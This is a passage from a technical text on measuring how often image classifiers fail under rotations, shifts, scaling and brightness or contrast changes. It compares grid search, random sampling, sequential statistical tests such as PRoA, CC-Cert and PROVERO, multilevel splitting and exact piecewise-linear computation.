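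Engstrom and colleagues rotate the image before shifting it. Shifting first would cover a different set of images, because the rotation would also turn the shift. For example, a shift of 3 pixels to the right followed by a 30° rotation moves the picture 2.6 pixels horizontally and 1.5 vertically. A diagonal shift of (3, 3) becomes roughly (1.1, 4.1), which is out of range if shifts are limited to 3 pixels in each direction.

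The difference would largely disappear if the allowed shifts filled a disc. Rotating a disc around its centre leaves it unchanged, so a uniformly drawn shift has the same distribution before and after the rotation. The two fractions could then differ only because of interpolation and pixels lost at the image borders.

Combined transformations can also use one interpolation or several. We can merge the backward maps into a single map and interpolate once, or produce a rotated image and then shift it. Pautov and colleagues do the latter, so their images are averaged twice. For example, shifting a one-pixel-wide white line on a black background by one pixel in a single step reproduces the line exactly. If we use two half-pixel steps instead, the network receives a line in the same place but blurred across three pixels, with values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

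### What to put in the empty borders

Rotating a square image by 30° within a fixed frame leaves 15.5% of the frame without source pixels, and rotating it by 10° leaves 7.3%. Something has to fill these corners, and it becomes part of the network's input along with the object.

The simplest option is to fill the empty areas with black, which the interpolation formula does automatically where there are no original pixels near the points it looks up. Other options are to mirror the image at its edges, to place it on a larger black canvas beforehand so that a rotation or shift cuts nothing off, or to start with a larger photograph and fill the frame with real surroundings.

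Engstrom and colleagues tested the first two options in 2017 on the same CIFAR-10 networks, over the ranges of their main experiment. For the standard network, random accuracy was 60.8% with black borders and 66.4% with mirrored ones. The average violation fraction was therefore about 39% or 34%, depending on a choice that has little to do with rotation. Grid accuracy moved the other way, from 8.1% with black borders to 5.4% with mirrored ones. Mirroring thus made failures rarer overall, but left fewer images with no failure anywhere on the grid. (The 8.1% is itself higher than the 2.8% in the main experiment, which also used black borders, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

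A network can also be more accurate with the kind of border it saw in training. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on randomly rotated and shifted images with black borders, its accuracy on random transformations was 91.1% with black borders and 87.7% with mirrored ones. Training with mirrored borders gave 88.4% with black borders and 91.1% with mirrored ones, and alternating between the two gave about 91% on both. The gap was larger in the grid scores, where the network trained with black borders scored 59.9% with black borders and 40.6% with mirrored ones.

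They also tried the black canvas, to check whether the failures came from cropping out parts of the picture. The failures persisted, so cropping couldn't be the only cause. On ImageNet, random accuracy was 63.39% in the standard setting and 46.59% on the canvas, which corresponds to average violation fractions of 37% and 53%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the border, because the canvas experiment used different networks, trained on padded images. On CIFAR-10, the same switch raised random accuracy from 60.9% to 70.2%, so even the direction of the change is hard to predict.

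None of the artificial fillings is realistic for a camera, because when it turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and new scenery enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss imitate this by resizing a photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and moving a 224 × 224 window over it. The window can move 16 pixels in each direction from the centre before it reaches the edge.

They contrast this with the cyclic shift, in which a column of pixels that leaves on the right reappears on the left, a change that cameras do not produce. One network in their 2024 comparison, AFC, gives the same answer for every cyclic shift by whole pixels by design, so its fraction of changed predictions under those shifts is exactly zero. With the moving window, about 1% of one-pixel shifts and 3.4% of nine-pixel shifts changed its predicted class.

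A moving window works for rotation too, if the original photograph is large enough. A square window of side $k$ stays inside a square photograph of side $N$ when it turns by $\varphi$ as long as

$$
k(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi) \leq N.
$$

A 224-pixel window in a 256-pixel photograph can rotate by only about 9° before its corners leave the photograph. To rotate by 30° and still contain only real image pixels, the window must be at most 187 pixels wide, or the photograph must be larger.

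### How far the label survives

If the range of rotations for a 6 includes every angle, it includes the half-turn that makes it a 9. A network that sensibly changes its answer at a quarter turn then has half of its answers counted as violations, although a person would give the same answers. The natural limit for this pair of digits is 90 degrees, because 6s and 9s rotated by up to $r$ degrees either way cannot coincide until $r$ reaches 90.

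Other cases have no such clear limit. A picture can become too small to recognise long before it looks like something else, and a large shift can remove the object from the frame. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend assume that the true class survives throughout the range. Shifman and Weiss checked a version of this condition and used only images in which the object remained fully visible in every window.

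If a network trained on transformed images scores well, that is evidence that the transformations preserve the label. Pautov and colleagues rotated handwritten MNIST digits by up to 50° in either direction. An ordinary network classified 18.8% of the digits correctly at every tested angle, while one trained on transformed digits did so for 98.0%. The rotated images evidently still contained enough information to identify the digits, but the ordinary network failed to use it. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the cause could be either the network or too wide a range.

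Ranges that are safe separately can also be destructive in combination. In the same 2021 experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 58.4% of images correctly at every tested setting when only brightness varied by up to 40%, and 91.6% when only contrast did. When both varied, the figure fell to 0.0%, and the network trained on transformed images reached only 0.4%. The reason may be that some combinations erase most of the image. If 40% means 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the darkest corner of the box turns $x$ into $0.6x - 0.4$. Every pixel below two thirds of full brightness becomes black, and white becomes a dark grey of 0.2, which would leave nothing recognisable in many photographs. The user then has to narrow the intervals or exclude the destructive combinations, in which case the set of allowed settings is no longer a box.

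The most direct way to check a range is to ask people. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) had 7,718 participants sort pictures into 16 categories after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. The pictures contained noise, blur, frost or colour changes of varying strength. As the strength increased, human accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point, which would make a defensible upper limit for a range. The study doesn't cover rotations, shifts or changes of size.

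### Conventional ranges and measured ones

In practice, authors mostly choose round numbers, and these differ between papers:

| Largest rotation either way | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 30° | 30° | 30° |
| Pautov and colleagues | 50° | 10° | – |
| Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend | – | 35° | 30° |
| Cohen and colleagues | 30° | 10° | 5° (a reduced version, TinyImageNet) |

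Engstrom and colleagues chose a rotation limit of 30° to keep the images visually similar to the originals. Cohen and colleagues, whose intended application is aircraft runway detection, use smaller angles for harder images. They try to prove that no angle in the range fails, which gets harder as the range widens. Neither group based its limits on measurements of how far a camera tilts.

The fraction means almost nothing without its range. In the earlier rotation example, with failures from 12° to 15° and from 22° to 23°, the fraction is 6.7% for a range of ±30°, 10% for ±15° and zero for ±10°.

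Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024), in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, instead set their limits by measuring loss of performance. They tested a network that marks railway tracks in images taken from the front of a train. They scored it by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the network's marking and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. They increased the strength of each parameter separately, step by step, over the whole dataset of 8,500 images, and set the limit at the value where the average score had dropped by about 1%.

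This rule puts a rotation angle, the density of rain and the strength of a blur on a common scale, which ±30° can't do. It has three weaknesses for measuring violation fractions:

- *It depends on the network under test.* If one network loses 1% at 5° and another at 20°, the weaker network gets the easier range. Their violation fractions are then not comparable. A fixed reference network, or human performance, would avoid this.
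- *An average hides individual images.* A limit that suits daylight can turn a night scene black. Otte and colleagues sorted their images into 30 groups and had to switch brightness off for five of them, among them night scenes and tunnels, because the failures it caused were trivial.
- *It treats one parameter at a time.* When they searched for the most damaging chain of six changes within the limits, the average loss ranged from 0.08 for yellow fields to 0.65 for night scenes and tunnels, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

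The third weakness matters when measuring a violation fraction, because limits chosen for each parameter separately do not guarantee that every combination within them is harmless. It is not a problem for their project, because they wanted to find damaging combinations.

Where records exist, it is better to take the range from the device itself. If a camera mount can tilt by at most 8°, the range should be ±8° plus a margin for error. This limit doesn't depend on the network, but somebody still has to check that the label stays correct throughout the range.

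### How the distribution changes the fraction

Suppose the scale factor $s$ runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and the network fails whenever $s$ is below 0.8. The probability distribution we choose for $s$ doesn't change which images fail, but it does change the fraction that fail.

- If all values of $s$ are equally likely, the fraction is $(0.8 - 0.7)/(1.3 - 0.7) = 16.7\%$.
- If all values of $\log s$ are, it is $\log(0.8/0.7)/\log(1.3/0.7) = 21.6\%$.
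- If all values of the area $s^2$ are, it is $(0.64 - 0.49)/(1.69 - 0.49) = 12.5\%$.

A paper could describe all three as "uniform over scales from 0.7 to 1.3". A user with a tolerance of 15% would accept the image under one and reject it under the other two.

The distribution of $s$ can also come from a physical model. Objects scattered evenly over flat ground are more often far away than near, because a ring of the same width at twice the distance has twice the area. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the density of $s$ is proportional to $1/s^3$. Small scales are then common, and the fraction of scalings that flip the output rises to 33.0%.

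A uniform distribution is better justified for angles. For example, microscope slides may lie at any angle, with no marking to show which way is up. If we rename the 40° direction as 0°, nothing about the slides changes, so the distribution of angles should not change either. The uniform distribution is the only one over the full circle that stays the same under every such renaming.

The argument is weaker for a range of ±30°, because a car's camera has an upright position and the range has ends. We are left with the principle that every degree counts equally unless we know that some tilts are more common. How we measure tilt matters little here. If we draw the slope $\tan\varphi$ uniformly instead of the angle, the result in the rotation example changes only from 6.7% to 6.6%.

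The same argument can be applied to scale. Changing the reference size multiplies every $s$ by a constant, and the weighting that this leaves unchanged is uniform in $\log s$. It gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the range from 0.5 to 1 counts as much as the range from 1 to 2. But scales, unlike rotation angles, are unbounded. There are infinitely many doublings, and giving each the same weight produces an infinite total, so no probability distribution over all scales has the full symmetry. The experimenter has to limit the range, and the measured fraction depends on the limits chosen. Contrast factors also combine by multiplication and have the same problem, with the clipping of pixel values as a further complication.

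Another approach is to make equal amounts of visible change equally likely. Shen and colleagues use a standard image-quality measure to estimate how much of the original image's visual information survives a transformation. They then average a network's performance with equal weight on each level of visible change, from none to total loss of that information. They point out that the same brightness offset can hide the objects in a bright picture and reveal them in a dark one. Sampling brightness offsets uniformly therefore affects visibility differently in different images.

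The weighting affected how networks ranked. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of degraded photographs, applies each kind of degradation at five fixed strengths. Shen and colleagues found that almost none of its Gaussian-noise images fall in the milder half of the visible range. The network SIN scored higher than a related one, SIN_IN_IN, on ImageNet-C, but lower when every degree of visible change counted equally. Their image-quality measure doesn't work for geometric changes, so it doesn't resolve the scale example. They also note that an even weighting isn't always right. A network for use in the Arctic, for instance, should perhaps be tested mostly on heavy snow.

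### A bound for a wrong distribution

The true distribution is usually unknown, but we may know roughly how far it departs from the one in the test. Let $q$ be the density in the test, $q_{\text{use}}$ the density in actual use, and $M$ a number such that

$$
q_{\text{use}}(\theta) \leq M\, q(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.
$$

If all settings in use lie in the box, integrating both sides over the violating set $V$ gives

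$$
v_{\text{use}} = \int_V q_{\text{use}}(\theta)\, d\theta \;\leq\; M \int_V q(\theta)\, d\theta = M v.
$$

The true fraction is therefore at most $M$ times the measured one, regardless of the network or where its failures lie.

In the scale example, suppose we measured 16.7% with uniform $s$ and the truth is one of the other distributions. Dividing its density by the uniform density gives the ratio, and $M$ is the largest value of that ratio between 0.7 and 1.3:

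| Distribution in use | Density ratio | $M$ | Bound | True fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in $\log s$ | $0.969/s$ | 1.385 | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Uniform in area | $s$ | 1.3 | 21.7% | 12.5% |
| Even scatter over the ground | $0.828/s^3$ | 2.414 | 40.2% | 33.0% |

The bound holds in every row. It is loosest for area, because the ratio there is largest at $s = 1.3$, far from the failures. If we know that all failures lie below $s = 0.8$, we only need to bound the ratio over that range. The ratio is at most 0.8 there, so the bound drops to 13.3%, close to the true 12.5%.

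We can estimate $M$ roughly from a log of past settings. Suppose we divide the angles from −30° to 30° into twelve strips of 5°, and the busiest strip contains 20% of a camera's pictures. A uniform distribution would put 8.3% there. If the density is roughly constant within each strip, $M$ is about 2.4, so if the measured fraction is 2%, the fraction in use is at most 4.8%. To meet a tolerance of 5%, the measured fraction can be at most 5%/2.4, or about 2.1%.

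If the log is good enough to describe the whole distribution, we don't need the bound. We can draw settings from that distribution, or keep the old test results and weight each one by $q_{\text{use}}/q$.

The bound fails if the camera leaves the box, because $q$ is zero there and no finite $M$ is large enough. The remedy is to count everything outside as a possible failure. If a share $\eta$ of the settings falls outside and $M$ describes the rest, the total failure probability is at most

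$$
(1 - \eta) M v + \eta.
$$

With 2% of the pictures outside the box, the guarantee of 4.8% becomes 6.7%.

$M$ grows as parameters are added. If they vary independently, their ratios multiply, so three parameters with a ratio of 1.385 each give $M = 2.7$. For the 3,072 independent pixel changes of a CIFAR-10 image, the same small error in each distribution gives an $M$ of about $10^{434}$, which makes the bound useless. Dependence between just two parameters can also raise $M$. If a camera always slides sideways as it tilts, the real settings lie close to a line through the box, where their density is far higher than the uniform one. This dependence cannot be detected from separate logs of angles and shifts, so $M$ has to be estimated from angles and shifts recorded together.

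## Estimating the fraction by grid and by random sampling

The parameter box contains infinitely many settings, and we can check the network's output at only finitely many of them. An estimate of the violation fraction therefore needs a rule for choosing which settings to check and a statement of how far the estimate may be from the true fraction.

### Grids

The simplest rule is to space the settings evenly. The grid that Engstrom and colleagues used for two shifts and an angle has 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 points, with gaps of 1.5 pixels and 2°. Halving every gap raises the number to 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941. In general, $m$ values for each of $d$ parameters require $m^d$ images. Adding scale, brightness and contrast, with five values each, increases the original grid from 775 to 96,875 points.

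The share of grid points that fail is a rough estimate of $v$. In the earlier rotation example, the network fails from 12° to 15° and from 22° to 23°, or 6.7% of the range. Suppose we place 30 angles 2° apart, starting somewhere between −30° and −28°. Three of the 30 fail for half of the possible starting angles, and only one fails for the other half, so the estimate is either 10% or 3.3%. If we choose the starting angle at random, the estimate is right on average.

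With one parameter, a finer grid soon fixes this. The number of grid points in each failing interval differs from the interval's exact share by less than one, so with two intervals and $N$ points the error in the estimated fraction is below $2/N$. For 3,000 angles that is 0.07 percentage points, whereas 3,000 random angles have a typical error of 0.46 percentage points. But this bound depends on the number of failing intervals, which the user doesn't know.

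The grid loses its advantage as parameters are added, because each parameter gets few distinct values. Suppose the horizontal shift ranges from −3 to 3 pixels and a network fails whenever the shift exceeds 1.4. The true fraction is 26.7%. Engstrom and colleagues' grid tests five horizontal shifts, and the network fails at two of them, 1.5 and 3, so the estimate is 40%. An estimate from 775 random settings is typically off by 1.6 percentage points.

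A grid can also miss failures altogether. Take a failing interval of angles 0.5° wide, somewhere in a 60° range, in which the network fails at every shift:

| Settings tried | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 31 angles, 2° apart | 25% |
| 31 random angles | 23% |
| 775-point grid | 25% |
| 775 random settings | 99.8% |

The full grid does no better than its 31 angles alone, because it repeats each of them 25 times. Random settings almost never repeat an angle. If the failures also occupy only 0.3 pixels of each shift range, the probability of finding one is 1% with the grid and 1.6% with 775 random settings.

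### Random draws and their error

For random sampling, we draw $N$ settings independently from the distribution $q$, transform the image with each, and count the wrong answers. The number of failures $k$ follows the binomial distribution,

$$P(k) = \binom{N}{k} v^k (1-v)^{N-k},$$

and the estimate of the fraction is $\hat v = k/N$. Nothing in the formula depends on the number of parameters, the shape of the violating set or the inner workings of the network.

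Hoeffding's inequality, which we used earlier to bound the pixel share, also limits the error of $\hat v$:

$$P(|\hat v - v| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

draws are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$ with confidence level $1-\delta$. For an error of 0.01 at 99.9% confidence, $N$ is about 38,000. Confidence is cheap and precision is expensive. Raising the confidence level to 99.99% adds about 11,500 draws, but halving the error takes 152,000 in total.

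The inequality has to cover the worst case, $v = 1/2$, where the count of failures varies most. The count varies less when few settings fail, so fewer draws are enough. At $v = 6.7\%$, about 6,700 draws give the same error and confidence under the normal approximation.

Often the user doesn't need the fraction itself, only whether it is below the tolerance $\tau$. If no draw fails, the answer follows directly from the binomial formula. A network with a violation fraction of $\tau$ or more passes $N$ draws with probability at most $(1-\tau)^N$, and we need this to be no more than $\delta$:

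$$N \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\tau)}.$$

For $\tau = 5\%$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this gives 135 draws, which support "below 5%" at 99.9% confidence if none of them fails. Allowing one failure requires 181 draws. The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. It is the fraction at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is $\delta$.

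Conformal inference, a method for predicting the range of a new observation from past ones, gives the same numbers. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image. For a classifier, we could record the strongest rival class's lead over the correct class at $m$ random settings and take the largest. By the paper's formula, at most a share $\epsilon$ of all settings exceeds that value, with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^m$. If the largest lead is negative, none of the draws failed and the result is the zero-failure rule. The value also gives the correct class's smallest margin over its rivals among the draws, which a count of failures does not.

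The zero-failure rule is hard to pass for networks that fail occasionally. An image with a violation fraction of 1% is well within a tolerance of 5%, but 135 draws will include no failures only 26% of the time. The natural response is to keep sampling when the first result is unclear.

### Why early stopping needs its own formula

Suppose we take 135 draws and accept the image if none fails. Otherwise, we continue to 181 draws and accept it if only one has failed. Each rule on its own has an error probability below 0.1%. Together, they accept an image whose true fraction is 5% with probability 0.16%, because there are two chances to accept it. The error grows with each additional check. If we recompute a fixed-sample interval after every draw and continue long enough, it will eventually exclude the true value.

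PRoA, the procedure of Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, avoids this by using an error margin that holds at all sample sizes at once. For one image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the network's scores on the original image, and let $d$ be half the difference between the two highest.
2. Draw a batch of random settings, transform the image with each, and compute the scores again.
3. Count a draw as stable if no class's score has moved by $d$ or more. Let $\hat\mu$ be the share of stable draws among all $n$ so far.
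4. Compute the margin
$$\varepsilon(\delta, n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}.$$
5. Certify the image if $\hat\mu - \varepsilon \geq 1-\tau$, and refuse it if $\hat\mu + \varepsilon < 1-\tau$. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a maximum number of draws.

The double logarithm in the formula widens the margin to account for checking the estimate repeatedly, but it grows so slowly that the margin still shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

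Step 3 comes from Pautov and colleagues, who proved that a stable draw can't have changed the label. If the two highest scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the top class's score stays above $p_1 - d$ and every other class's score stays below $p_2 + d$. Both limits equal the midpoint between $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the top class still has the highest score.

A draw can count as unstable even when the label stays the same. Let the scores be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that $d = 0.15$. If a rotation changes them to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the network gives the same answer with more certainty, but the draw counts as unstable because the top score has moved by 0.3. A certificate from PRoA is therefore valid for the label at the stated confidence level, but a refusal shows only that the scores often move a lot, and the violation fraction may still be below the tolerance. Since PRoA records only a yes or no for each draw,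 it could check directly whether the label had changed, which would avoid these false alarms and use the same network evaluations.

### What the adaptive margin costs and buys

With no unstable draws, a tolerance of 5% and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, PRoA certifies an image once $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.05, which takes roughly 3,800 draws, compared with 180 for the zero-failure rule. A one-sided Hoeffding bound with a sample size fixed in advance takes 1,843 draws, about ten times as many as the zero-failure rule, because it doesn't account for how little a count near zero varies. Allowing sampling to stop at any time roughly doubles the number again.

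In return, the user doesn't have to guess the sample size. Clear cases end early and doubtful ones continue, with the same guarantee. A newer kind of rule keeps this freedom at a much lower cost. *Confidence sequences* are intervals that cover the true value at every sample size simultaneously. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds them from a ratio that we can write, for $k$ failures in $n$ draws, as

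$$M_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 r^k(1-r)^{n-k}\,w(r)\,dr}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the observed results averaged over all possible fractions $r$ with weights $w$, and the denominator is the probability of the same results if the fraction is $p$. If $p$ is the true fraction, $M_n(p)$ has an expected value of 1 at every $n$, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. We can therefore discard each $p$ as soon as $M_n(p)$ reaches $1/\delta$.

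*ProCerDCL* (2026), a paper on checking compilers that translate trained networks into faster code, includes a test of this type with weights from the Beta(½, ½) distribution, $w(r) = 1/(\pi\sqrt{r(1-r)})$. Applied to a tolerance of 5% with $\delta = 10^{-4}$, it compares with PRoA's margin like this, if the observed share of failures equals the true one:

| Share of failing draws | Decision | Draws, PRoA's margin | Draws, Beta mixture |
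|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | certify | 3,800 | 245 |
| 2% | certify | 10,700 | 1,060 |
| 4% | certify | 98,000 | 12,600 |
| 50% | refuse | 45 | 14 |

*ProCerDCL* also has a simpler variant, which checks the data only after each batch and divides $\delta$ among the planned checks. With ten checks, each gets $10^{-5}$, and the number of samples needed when none fail rises from 180 to 225.

The slow cases in the table do occur in practice. In 2022, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend tested 500 CIFAR-10 images under brightness and contrast changes, with $\delta = 10^{-10}$ and a maximum of 10,000 draws, and got no decision for 14 of them. After 10,000 draws the margin is still 4.2 percentage points, so an image remains undecided if between 0.8% and 9.2% of its draws are unstable. An exact binomial test of 10,000 draws could place most of that range clearly above or below 5%.

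On ImageNet, with the same $\delta$, the average number of draws per image ranged from 2,420 to 9,950. Certification takes at least 6,900 draws at this confidence level, so averages below that must be due to images that PRoA quickly refused to certify. The lowest average, 2,420, was for a network tested under blurring, where PRoA certified only 17% of the images. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend attribute long running times to error bounds that are too loose for a quick decision. Zhao lists a later tool that applies the same adaptive inequality to networks that generate images from text.

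### Bounds from the size of score changes

Pautov and colleagues' own method, CC-Cert, tries to get more from each draw by using how far the scores moved. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any class's score under a random transformation, and $d$ half the original lead, as before. The label can change only if $Z \geq d$. For every $t > 0$, the Chernoff–Cramér inequality gives

$$P(Z \geq d) \leq \frac{E[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}.$$

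If $Z$ is usually far below $d$, the right-hand side can be tiny. But it contains an expected value that nobody knows, so CC-Cert estimates it:

1. Draw 200 random settings and compute the average of $e^{tZ}$ over them.
2. Divide by $e^{td}$, and choose the $t$ from a list of 500 that makes the result smallest.
3. Repeat the first two steps 30 times, keep the largest result, and divide it by 0.9 for safety.

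This takes 6,000 draws. The procedure is wrong if all 30 averages fall too far below the true expected value. For a fixed $t$, Pautov and colleagues bound the probability of that by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 200\,(1-0.9)^2/C_v^2}\right)^{30},$$

where $C_v$ is the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ divided by its mean. They assume that $C_v$ is about 1, which makes the bound smaller than $10^{-14}$. If $C_v$ is 10, it is 55%.

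Rare failures cause this problem. Suppose the scores change at only one setting in 20,000, where the label flips with $Z = 1$. For large $t$, $C_v$ is then about 140. There is a 74% chance that all 6,000 draws miss the failures, and CC-Cert then gives a bound of practically zero when the true fraction is 0.005%.

Pautov and colleagues present the small number of draws as an advantage, since a Clopper–Pearson limit of $10^{-4}$ needs at least 10,000. They correctly explain that their method uses the distribution of $Z$, not just the count of errors. But the draws give no information about parts of the distribution they didn't reach. For those parts, the result depends on the assumption about $C_v$, which the user can't check from the same draws.

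A 2021 result from CC-Cert suggests that random draws can miss a failing region. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under combined scaling and brightness changes, CC-Cert put the failure probability below $10^{-10}$ for 10.4% of the images. The network was right at every point on a grid for 10.2%. If both figures cover the same 500 images, at least one image has a bound below $10^{-10}$ even though the grid found a failure. The failing region could be that small, but more likely the draws missed it.

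### Deciding on which side of a threshold the fraction lies

PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, tests whether the fraction is at most a threshold $\theta$. The user sets $\theta$ and a gap $\eta$. PROVERO is meant to answer "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the fraction is at most $\theta$, and "no" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it exceeds $\theta + \eta$. Either answer is acceptable in between. Without the gap, a fraction just above $\theta$ could require arbitrarily many draws.

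Estimating the fraction to within half the gap would settle the question, but at great cost. For $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, Baluta and colleagues' formula gives 55 million draws. If the true fraction is 0.3, that precision is wasted. PROVERO first asks easier questions, each with two limits $\theta_1 < \theta_2$ that are far apart, and tests whether the fraction lies below $\theta_1$ or above $\theta_2$. The number of draws for one such test is

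$$N = \ln(1/\delta') \left(\frac{\sqrt{2\theta_2} + \sqrt{3\theta_1}}{\theta_2 - \theta_1}\right)^{2},$$

so wide intervals are cheap. On the lower side, PROVERO starts with the interval from 0 to $\theta$ and tries to prove that the fraction is small. On the upper side, it starts with the interval from $\theta + \eta$ to 1 and tries to prove that the fraction is large. If neither test succeeds, it halves both intervals towards the threshold and tries again. To keep the total error below $\delta$, it gives each test an equal part $\delta'$ of it. In the example with a true fraction of 0.3, Baluta and colleagues report 4,246 draws.

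PROVERO still needs about as many draws as full estimation when the fraction is close to the threshold. In the 2020 experiments, which sampled pixel changes, it used 27 to 687 times fewer draws than estimation, depending on the settings, but one large ImageNet network still took an average of about 658,000 draws per image at $\theta = \eta = 0.001$. The procedure requires only that the draws be independent, so it applies equally to angles and shifts.

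The guarantee has a flaw for small thresholds. The Chernoff bound that Baluta and colleagues print,

$$P(\hat p \geq \mu + \eta) \leq e^{-N\eta^2/3\mu},$$

is valid only if the deviation $\eta$ is no larger than the mean $\mu$. Some of PROVERO's widest intervals break this condition. With $\theta = \eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the first test on the upper side uses about 16 draws, and a single failure among them leads to "no". An image whose fraction is exactly 0.001 should get "yes" with probability 99%, but this test alone rejects it in about 1.6% of runs. The damage is small, and exact binomial limits avoid it. *ProCerDCL* tests pairs of thresholds with Clopper–Pearson intervals and stops as soon as an interval clears one of them.

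### Very rare failures

Plain random sampling is enough for a tolerance of 1% or 5%, but a tolerance of one in a million requires far more draws. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on the failure of engineered systems, estimating a probability near $10^{-r}$ with a relative error of 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ draws. Estimating a fraction of $10^{-6}$ therefore takes about a hundred million draws.

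Webb and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting in such cases. It relies on the function $s$, the strongest rival's lead. Draws with a lead just below zero are near-failures, and the method works its way from these to real ones:

1. Draw 10,000 settings and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set a level $L_1$ that the highest 10% of the values reach, and discard the other settings.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
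4. Move each copy by a random walk of 1,000 small steps, rejecting every step that would take $s$ below $L_1$. The copies spread out over the region above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level, until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each level and the share of the last group that fails. If each of four levels keeps 10% of its samples, and 30% of the last group fails, the estimate is $0.1^4 \times 0.3 = 3 \times 10^{-5}$.

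With these settings, the random walks take ten million network evaluations at each new level. For a fraction of $10^{-5}$, splitting takes about 40 million evaluations and plain sampling takes ten million. For $10^{-6}$, splitting takes about 50 million and plain sampling takes a hundred million. A problem with only a few parameters therefore needs splitting if the tolerance is around one in a million or lower, or at somewhat higher tolerances if shorter walks are enough. In Webb and colleagues' six-input collision example, splitting found the eight kinds of failure that plain sampling missed. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

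The result is an estimate without the confidence limits that a binomial count provides. Webb and colleagues note that it is unbiased if the walks sample each region perfectly and $s$ has a continuous distribution. Clipping can break the second condition, because all brightness settings that turn a picture completely white give the same $s$. Imperfect walks also bias the result. In tests on the collision example, keeping more than 10% at each level increased the bias.

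Separate failing regions are a bigger problem for rotations, whose failures often form several intervals. Suppose the rival class comes close to winning over a wide range of angles near −20° without winning at any of them, but wins in a strip 0.001° wide at 13°. In about 85% of runs, none of the 10,000 initial draws lands in the strip. The copies then gather around −20°, and the walk's small steps are unlikely to take them to 13°. If none gets there, the level never reaches zero, so the method stops at its lower limit and reports a fraction of zero.

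*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) addresses this weakness with techniques from evolutionary search that look for several peaks at once. On a range of numerical examples, the paper's estimator consistently avoided the breakdowns that other methods showed when there were several peaks. With one to three parameters, it is also easy to plot $s$ over a coarse grid first and start the walks from every peak.

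### Many images, and two percentages that look alike

A confidence level of 99.9% applies to one image. If we test 1,000 images at that level, about one certificate may be wrong. To be 99.9% sure that all certificates are right, we can divide the permitted error by 1,000, giving $\delta = 10^{-6}$ for each image. The zero-failure count for a tolerance of 5% then only doubles, from 135 to 270.

Hashemi and colleagues point out that guarantees for whole images weaken as the number of separately certified pixels grows. The tolerances for each pixel add up. If each of 1,000 pixels may have the wrong label at 0.1% of settings, every setting could have at least one wrong pixel. It is better to count a setting as a single failure if any pixel is wrong.

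The tolerance is how often the network may fail, and the confidence level measures how far we can trust the test. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend go up to a confidence level of $1 - 10^{-30}$, but their tolerance is always 5%, so a network that fails at one angle in 25 satisfies it. A mistake in the software is also far more likely than an error probability of $10^{-30}$. Pautov and colleagues label a failure probability below $10^{-10}$ "high confidence in certification", although that number is a tolerance.

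Some methods that otherwise resemble proofs also use sampling. *BaB-prob* (2025), a tool for checking networks under random pixel noise, splits the problem into cases by the states of individual neurons. It then estimates the probability of each case by random sampling, so its certificates also have a confidence level, which was above $1 - 10^{-4}$ for nearly all of the problems tested.

A confidence level does not account for error in the choice of $q$. If cameras tilt more in use than in the test, extra draws make the estimate more precise but do not correct it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a conservative estimator for when the distribution of changes is unknown.

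## Exact computation for brightness, contrast and one-axis shifts

Random sampling leaves a margin of error, but for brightness, contrast and shifts along one axis we can often compute an image's violation fraction exactly. These transformations move the image along straight lines in pixel space, and many networks divide that space into finitely many pieces and are linear on each. Within a piece, the difference between the correct class's score and another class's score changes at a constant rate, so we can solve for the setting at which the difference reaches zero.

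### Straight lines through a piecewise-linear network

Varying the brightness offset $\beta$ moves the image along a straight line. Varying the contrast factor $\alpha$, which multiplies each pixel value, also gives a straight line, from a black image at $\alpha = 0$ through the original at $\alpha = 1$. If the software scales around a fixed grey level instead, the line starts at a uniform image of that grey. When both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary, the images $\alpha x + \beta$ fill part of a plane.

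A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its scores are linear functions of the image. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a small group of values, is also linear until a different value becomes the largest.

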